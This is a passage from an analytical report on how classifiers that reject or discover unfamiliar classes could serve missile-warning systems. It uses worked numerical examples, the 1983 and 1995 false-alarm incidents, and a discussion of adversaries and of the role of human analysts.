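Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson raised a related objection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), that most unusual network traffic is harmless. This would be a problem even for a perfect detector of new classes. If a company installs a new backup program, its connections form a new class and the detector is right to flag them, but the operator still has to find out that they are harmless.

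Grouping rejected inputs can prevent some repeated false alarms. An analyst can examine a few of the backup program's connections, label the group and add it to the known classes, after which the classifier should stop flagging them. With rejection alone, the same alarms would continue. Masud and colleagues likewise expect that when a new kind of intrusion is discovered, experts will study its cause and find a remedy. The analyst must still judge whether each group is dangerous. Grouping also helps only if harmless oddities recur, because a thousand connections that are each unusual in a different way do not form a group.

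Konrad Rieck and colleagues applied the same idea to malicious software in *Automatic Analysis of Malware Behavior using Machine Learning* (2011). Their system alternates between classification, which assigns programs to groups it has already found, and clustering, which looks for new groups among the programs that don't fit. This lets analysts concentrate on what is new.

Explanations could shorten each examination. CADE, a security system from 2021, detects samples that have drifted from the training data and indicates which features set them apart. An analyst who learns that a group of connections stands out for the volume of data sent at night has a better starting point than one who sees only the label "unknown". But the same explanation would fit both a backup program and a thief copying files, so the analyst would need other evidence to distinguish the two.

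### How mistakes enter later training

When a system learns from its own output, mistakes at each stage affect the next. Discovery can only find new classes among the inputs that the classifier rejects. In one test by Shu and colleagues, more than half of the characters from hidden classes never reached the pool of rejected inputs, so even perfect grouping could not have recovered them.

Missed inputs can also make later misses more likely. Suppose the satellite's cut-off is 5, and the classifier updates its class averages with every event it accepts. The average for missile launches, (4, 0), is based on nine examples. Two new events arrive at (2, −4.5), the position of event 3. Both are within 5 of the average, so the classifier accepts them as missile launches and the average moves to (3.6, −0.8). Before the move, an event at the position of event 2 would have been 5.6 from the average,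 and the classifier would have rejected it. Now it would be 4.7 away, so the classifier would accept it as a missile launch even though it belongs to the new class.

Zhu and colleagues explain that if a network maps unknown inputs into the region of a known class, later training on those inputs as a new class changes that region and can make the network forget the known class.

False rejections can distort a new class when they are labelled along with the rest of the rejected pool. If an analyst labelled all five events in the satellite's pool "gas flare" without checking each one, NNO would include the large wildfire in the class average. The average would then be (−0.4, −3.4) instead of (1, −4.9). A real gas flare at (2.5, −5.5) would be 3.6 from that average, outside the cut-off of 3, so NNO would reject it. Without the wildfire in the average, NNO would have recognised the flare.

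In *Towards Open-Set Object Detection and Discovery*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022) try to limit this effect in a system that finds objects in photographs. The system stores recognised objects in one memory and rejected ones in another, then groups objects from both with a form of semi-supervised k-means. A wrongly rejected object can then rejoin its known class instead of shifting the centre of a new group.

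The protection is incomplete in two ways. The algorithm's last step assigns every rejected object to a new group, even those that had joined a known class. The large wildfire would not move the centre for gas flares, but it would still be labelled "gas flare", and training a classifier on these labels would reintroduce the error. The memory of known objects also relies on the detector's labels. If the detector mistakes a new object for a known one, the algorithm treats it as correctly labelled and can't move it to a new group.

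Geng and Chen argue that rejecting inputs and discovering classes in separate steps easily leads to worse results than doing both together. With a cut-off of 5, the satellite's classifier accepts event 3 as a missile launch because it classifies each event separately. A method that processed the whole batch together could use the fact that event 3 is much closer to events 1 and 2 than to any missile launch.

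Their alternative uses a *hierarchical Dirichlet process*, a statistical model that lets the number of groups grow with the data. It divides the known classes and the incoming batch into subclasses, which they can share. Before the model considers an input's features, the chance that the input joins one of the batch's existing subclasses is proportional to the subclass's size. The chance that it joins none of them is

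α₀ / (i − 1 + α₀)

where i − 1 is the number of inputs already placed and α₀ is a constant. With nine inputs placed and α₀ = 1, a subclass with six members has a prior chance of 60%, and the chance of joining none is 10%. The model then adjusts these chances according to how well the input fits. An input that joins none of the batch's subclasses may share one with a known class or start an entirely new one.

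Geng and Chen count it as an advantage that the method needs no rejection cut-off, but the choice of α₀ has some of the same effect, because a higher value produces more subclasses. Joint decisions help most when inputs arrive in batches, so they offer little to an operator who must respond to a single event.

Even a correct discovery can cause later errors if the system represents the new class badly. The single-model version of OLINDDA merged each new class into one description of everything known. Masud and colleagues explain that this description became too general, so the detector treated most later classes as familiar. As a result, it missed 96.9% of new-class inputs in the network data and raised almost no false alarms. Keeping a separate model for each class reduced the miss rate to 13.2%.

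An operator can catch some of these errors by keeping a set of examples with verified labels out of every update and testing the classifier on them after each one. A fall in accuracy would reveal forgetting, and a rise in rejections would show that the boundaries of known classes had become too tight. The test would not reveal a known class that had expanded to absorb a new one, since its original members would still get the right label. To detect that, people would have to check a sample of accepted inputs as well as rejected ones.

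## Which approach suits a warning system that must learn new threats?

Missile-warning operators may have only minutes to assess an event, which favours a method that works on one input at a time. They may also see a new threat only a few times a year, and a classifier that only rejects unfamiliar inputs learns nothing from them. The choice between rejection, discovery and a combination of the two therefore depends largely on how often a threat recurs and how many other inputs the system rejects.

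### How missile warning identifies an event

In 2018, US Strategic Command released a redacted copy of its 2011 instruction on missile warning. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, cautions that newer procedures may have replaced parts of it, but considers the main design still relevant. The instruction divides warning into three steps:

1. Detection separates an event, such as a missile launch, from background noise, such as solar glare.
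2. Discrimination uses features such as location and direction to decide whether the event threatens US interests.
3. Notification sends the result to command centres.

Noise that resembles a launch can still produce a report. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of these anomalous reports but never eliminate them.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains how detection worked on the Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites, which the United States first launched in 1970. Each satellite scanned the visible face of the Earth every ten seconds, in squares about one kilometre across. Onboard software removed the slowly varying background and sent any signal above a cut-off to the ground. A missile would usually have moved to another square by the next scan, while most natural signals would have moved little, so comparing scans removed many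 false signals.

The Space Force retired the last two DSP missile-warning satellites in September 2026 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). Their sensors had also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions. Missile warning now relies on three constellations of infrared satellites and two types of ground radar (U.S. Space Force, *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery*).

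Before launching a retaliatory strike, the United States requires two different information sources to confirm an incoming missile, a rule known as *dual phenomenology*. These sources are mainly infrared satellites and radar, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*.

Under the 2011 instruction, any missile that could threaten North America, US forces or allies counts as a threat. An operator can therefore warn of a new type of missile based on its path, without recognising the type. A classifier that learned the type could still help identify later launches or link an attack to earlier tests.

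### What is public about machine learning in missile warning

Existing early-warning systems are semi-automated, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for AI software to combine satellite images, radar and other data on missile threats (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). In its request, the unit acknowledges that existing tools have difficulty tracking emerging threats and keeping threat models current. The software should display results within five seconds of receiving data, preferably within two, and attach a confidence score to each alert.

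In April 2025, Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, awarded SciTec a $259 million contract for software that processes satellite data on the ground. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) presents AI as decision support for operators who have too much information. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judge that nuclear operations are getting lower priority than other military uses of AI.

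These sources show what the Pentagon wants and what companies offer, but not how well an operational system handles a new kind of event.

### Experiments on radar, radio and infrared data

Many open-set experiments on radar images use MSTAR, which contains images of ten kinds of ground target. The images come from *synthetic aperture radar* (SAR), which combines echoes received along a flight path. *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* (2023) treats six of the classes as known and four as unknown, for an openness of 0.13, the same as in the standard CIFAR-10 test.

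The method trains the network to reject unknown classes. In each round, it picks four of the six known classes at random and treats the other two as unknown. The network can therefore learn to reject real radar targets without seeing images from the four test classes.

Researchers have also tried a combined design on MSTAR. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) describes a classifier by Dang and colleagues that detects new classes and then learns them, and an extension meant to keep it recognising the old ones. According to the paper, earlier methods generalise poorly because they do not account for the distinctive way objects scatter radar signals.

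In *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) added a module for detecting unknown classes to a target classifier. They report that it outperformed many open-set methods on CIFAR-10 and on DSIAC, a collection of visible and infrared images that includes military vehicles.

Work on radar emitters more often starts with grouping, because a receiver may pick up pulses from an unknown number of radars at once. In *Deinterleaving RADAR emitters with optimal transport distances*, Mottier, Chardon and Pascal (2023) first form clusters small enough that each should contain pulses from only one emitter. Because an emitter can behave in several ways and fill several clusters, they then merge clusters with similar distributions of pulses. Their method separated complex signals, but the signals were simulated.

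*Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) describes a system that rejects radio signals from unknown drones and then clusters them. Most clusters matched the true drone types, but one type dominated two clusters. The paper suggests that the drones' signals differed when they were hovering, recording or navigating, and that the conditions under which the signals were captured may also have caused the split. If a new missile behaved similarly, a warning system could sort ten test flights into two groups of five.

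These experiments test relevant algorithms, but on data unlike those of missile warning. MSTAR and DSIAC show vehicles on the ground, whereas a warning satellite tracks a heat source that changes as it rises. In the MSTAR test, 40% of the classes are unknown, while a real threat might account for one event in 100,000. The drone signals are closer to missile-warning data in that they vary with what the drone is doing.

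### Two harmless events that looked like attacks

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had entered service that year reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker responsible for validating such warnings. He expected a real attack to be massive, decided that nobody would start a war with five missiles, and took no action.

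Forden and colleagues think that high clouds over a missile field in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors. Their reflections then looked like the glow of missile exhaust.

A rejecting classifier would have helped only if it measured something that distinguished the reflections from exhaust. If it had measured only brightness, it would probably have accepted them as launches. Movement between scans might have distinguished them from launches, if the satellite recorded it well enough. Grouping the signals could have made the alarm more convincing, since a small attack would also produce five similar signals from one missile field.

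Petrov's reasoning resembled rejection, but he judged the whole pattern instead of each signal. Five launches did not fit the attack he expected. That rule worked in 1983, but it would have failed against an opponent who began with five missiles.

On 25 January 1995, NASA and Norwegian scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the Northern Lights. Scientists had launched many rockets there, but this one had a different configuration, and Russian radars could not distinguish it from a US Trident missile.

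The rocket also resembled a Trident at several stages of its flight. Its burnt-out third stage trailed behind it much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. Its fourth stage had about the same speed and altitude as a Trident's second stage, and the rocket ejected its nosecone at a similar point. It was flying away from Russia, but on a path that a missile might have taken to blind Russian radars before a larger attack.

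A classifier that used only these radar measurements would probably have labelled the rocket a Trident. One that also estimated the launch point might have returned "unknown", because the flight resembled a Trident's but began at a research range. Operators would then have known not to rely on the match. Grouping would have been of little use with only one event, and records of earlier Andøya launches might not have matched the new configuration.

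Evidence from another sensor probably mattered more. Forden and colleagues believe that Russian satellites detected no launches from US missile fields, which made a coordinated attack seem unlikely. But the satellites could not rule out a Trident launch from the Atlantic, and Russian leaders reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

Both events were harmless and new to the warning system, but each resembled a known kind of event in the data from the sensor that raised the alarm. A perfect detector of new classes would have flagged them as new but could not have established that they were harmless.

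### Ten threats in a million events

Suppose a warning network records a million events in a year, and ten come from a new kind of threat. Suppose also that its detector rejects 95% of the new threat's events and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. This example shows how rarity affects each method.

| | New threat | Known classes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in a year | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |
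| Rejected | 9.5 | 10,000 | 10,009 |
| Accepted as known | 0.5 | 989,990 | 989,991 |

The rejected pool therefore holds nine or ten threat events among about 10,000 false alarms. Analysts would receive 27 rejected events a day and see the new threat about once every five weeks. Harmless new classes would add more rejections, and these would be correct.

The assumed error rates are optimistic. Li and colleagues measured 5% false alarms and 66.5% misses for the maximum softmax probability on photographs. At those rates, the pool would hold about 50,000 events, only three or four of them threats. The operator also could not guarantee the 95% in advance, because with threats this rare, the theorem of Liu and colleagues would require about 55 trillion events in each sample.

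A discovery method that needs 20 examples to identify a new class will take about two years to collect them. By then the pool will hold about 21,000 events. ECSMiner's setting requires more than 50 examples, which would take over five years to collect even if the system stored every event that long.

A lower minimum shortens the wait but allows more false groups. With a minimum of five, the threat could form a group in about six months. The number of false groups would depend on how finely the embedding separates events.

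To see the effect, suppose the false alarms fall at random across equal regions of the embedding space, while all the threat events fall in one region. After a year, the pool would look like this:

| Number of regions | Average false alarms per region | Regions with at least five false alarms | Contents of the threat's region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | About 971 | About 20 events, half of them threats |
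| 10,000 | 1 | About 37 | 10 or 11 events, nearly all threats |

In the first case, grouping would hardly narrow the search. In the second, fewer than 40 groups would have five or more members, and an analyst could find the threat by examining all of them. False alarms in practice would not be so evenly spread. Fires in the same region, for example, might form a few large groups that an analyst could dismiss together.

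Methods that favour groups of equal size would work poorly on this pool. Dividing it into 50 such groups would put the threat in a group with about 190 other events.

Generalized category discovery could reduce the pool by returning false alarms to their known classes. If it returned 90% of them and kept every threat event, about 1,000 false alarms would remain. Analysts would have far fewer events to review, but that rate may be hard to reach because the pool consists of events that were difficult to classify in the first place.

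A second kind of sensor could help more. Suppose radar independently confirmed 95% of the threat events as unknown but only 1% of the false alarms. About 100 false alarms and nine threat events would remain, or one threat in every 12 events. The gain would be smaller if the same conditions caused errors in both sensors. Confirmation also takes time. Forden and colleagues estimate that satellites could report a launch from the United States tens of minutes before Russian ground radars detected it.

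### Rejection, discovery and a combined design

A warning system could use rejection alone and leave people to examine the events it flags. It could instead use discovery alone, collecting all its events and looking for new groups at intervals. A combined design rejects unfamiliar events as they arrive, groups them later, and adds a class once someone has identified what a group represents.

| Need | Rejection alone | Discovery alone | Combined design |
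|---|---|---|---|
| First occurrence | Can flag it | Usually needs more examples | Can flag it |
| Decision time | Scores each event on arrival | Waits for a group | Flags on arrival and groups later |
| Recognising repeats | Labels each one "unknown" | Can link them | Can link them, then recognise the added class |
| Telling threat from harmless novelty | Gives only a novelty score | Gives analysts several cases to compare | Adds labels from earlier investigations |
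| Resisting an opponent | Vulnerable to imitation of known classes | Vulnerable to varied attacks and decoys | Vulnerable to all of these, and to misleading updates |

Rejection alone makes most sense when threats are too rare to form groups and people can examine every alarm. Because the classifier never changes, it can't forget old classes or learn from a wrong label. Examining the 10,009 rejected events in the example for ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. An analyst who saw them all might notice that the third threat resembled the first two, but the three would have arrived weeks apart, with more than 1,000 other events in between.

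Discovery alone is best for studying an archive. It can examine every stored event, including those that a rejecting classifier would have accepted by mistake, so it has to find the ten threats among a million events instead of 10,000. It could help analysts reconstruct a secret test programme, but it would be too late to warn of the first launch.

The combined design is most useful in a war. According to Hayes, six to 20 missiles are typical of a quiet shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, but hundreds may fly in a day during conflicts such as the one in Ukraine. If an army fired 30 missiles of a new type in one night, a detector with a 95% detection rate would reject 28 or 29 of them as unknown. The system could group them by morning, and analysts could add the new class before the next attack. Zhu and colleagues likewise describe making this update once a discovered class has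 enough data.

An opponent could try to exploit any of the three. A missile that imitates a known harmless event may avoid rejection. The opponent could also change the fuel or flight path between tests, which could keep repeated launches from forming a group. Decoys could fill the pool with groups that waste analysts' time.

Learning new classes gives an adversary another way to evade the system. Suppose a state launches 30 research rockets with an unusual heat signature. Analysts correctly identify them as harmless, and the classifier learns the class "research rocket". The state then puts a warhead on the same type of rocket. The updated classifier would classify the launch as harmless, while one that never learned the class would still flag it as unknown.

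Operators could limit this danger by running the original classifier alongside the updated one and examining events that the two classify differently. They should also keep checking the path of every missile, whatever its class. A research rocket heading for a city is a threat under the 2011 instruction even if the classifier recognises its engine.

With these precautions, the combined design suits a warning system best, because it keeps the immediate alarm and adds a way to recognise repeats. At ten events a year, though, its main benefit over rejection would be helping analysts connect related cases. Automatic learning would contribute little until the threat became more common.

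### What "unknown" should trigger

A self-driving car can slow down for an unknown object, but a strategic warning system has no equally safe default. In the million-event example, treating every rejected event as an attack would produce 27 alerts a day, while ignoring all rejected events would make rejection pointless.

When the classifier labels an event "unknown", the most useful response is usually to seek more evidence. The system could direct another satellite or a radar to the event, send the raw data to an analyst and compare the event with the rejected pool. Meanwhile, it should continue to calculate where the object might land. If that calculation shows a threat, operators should not have to wait for the classifier to identify the object.

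How quickly to act depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For missiles with short flight times, the 2011 instruction puts speed ahead of certainty, even though this means more false reports. If an object heading for a base is labeled unknown, troops could reasonably take shelter, because a false alarm would do them little harm compared with a missed attack. That label should not count as confirmation for a nuclear response.

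The instruction repeatedly calls for "unambiguous" information for strategic warning. Hayes objects that real information is usually degraded and that a system designed on any other assumption is likely to mislead. Rejection is a partial remedy because it lets operators report that an event fits no known class instead of choosing the nearest one. In 1995, rejection might have made the ambiguity visible, though it would not have removed it.

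The Defense Innovation Unit wants confidence scores, but an alert that showed only a softmax probability, such as the 98% for event 3 in the satellite example, would mislead the operator. Each alert should also carry a separate novelty score.

Checks may also weaken when operators need them most. In peacetime, the 2011 instruction requires an operator at a theatre warning site to take two separate actions before releasing a missile report, but in a crisis or war the site commander can reduce this to one. That saves time, but unfamiliar events may also be more common in a crisis, so the report should keep "unknown" visible even when operators are under pressure to classify the event.

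### Who should label a group?

For theatre events, the 2011 instruction makes the Missile Warning Center responsible for deciding whether reports are real or false. Its staff must forward a worst-case interpretation and identify any information they know to be false. They must judge each event under time pressure, but labelling a group of events can wait for specialists to consult other evidence, such as photographs of the launch site or records of planned flights.

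Those specialists must determine both what caused the events and whether they are dangerous. The label "solid-fuel rocket", for example, describes a cause but not its purpose. If a system offered only the labels "threat" and "harmless", an analyst who had established only the cause might have to guess whether the events were dangerous. A provisional label would let the classifier recognise repeats while the investigation continued.

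Analysts also need to be able to merge groups. In the drone experiment, two groups contained mostly the same type of drone, and labelling them separately would have created a false class. Small groups make this harder to notice. If ten examples of a missile were split evenly between two groups, each analyst might see only five.

Analysts cannot use a discovery method to recover a distinguishing feature from data that the satellite discarded. Forden and colleagues estimate that DSP satellites sent about half a percent of their infrared data to the ground, because software on board removed most of the background. Russian satellites sent nearly all of theirs. This required a faster data link, but it gave engineers a detailed record of natural backgrounds that could help them reduce false alarms.

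### Can simulated threats replace missing examples?

Engineers can simulate the heat, speed and path of a missile that nobody has launched. If the simulation is accurate, the classifier can learn the threat from simulated examples before the missile first appears. The classifier then treats the threat as a known class, so the system no longer depends on rejecting it as unknown.

Simulation works only for threats that someone has imagined and can model well. Simulating ordinary missiles would not have prepared a classifier for the cloud reflections of 1983, and a general model of research rockets might not have reproduced the sequence of stages that made the Black Brant resemble a Trident. Simulations should therefore include unusual harmless events as well as weapons.

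A network may also learn quirks of the simulator. Suppose the brightness of every simulated launch changes slightly more smoothly than that of a real one. The network could use that smoothness to recognise simulated threats, score well in testing and miss the real weapon. Testing on real launches of known missiles can reveal some of this problem, but the new threat may differ from the simulation in other ways.

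Simulated events are safer to use for testing a detector than as a substitute for evidence. Engineers could add them to recorded data and count how many the detector rejects. With about 460 independent examples, they could measure a detection rate near 95% to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. To test for novelty, they would have to leave whole types of simulated missile out of training, as the MSTAR method does with real targets. The result would apply only to those types.

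The simulated events must also stay out of live warnings. On 9 November 1979, US missile crews received warning of a massive Soviet strike because someone had loaded a training tape into a command-centre computer by mistake. The tape imitated all the signals of an attack, so nothing in them would have led a classifier to reject them. US leaders discovered the error when they checked the raw satellite data, which showed no launches.
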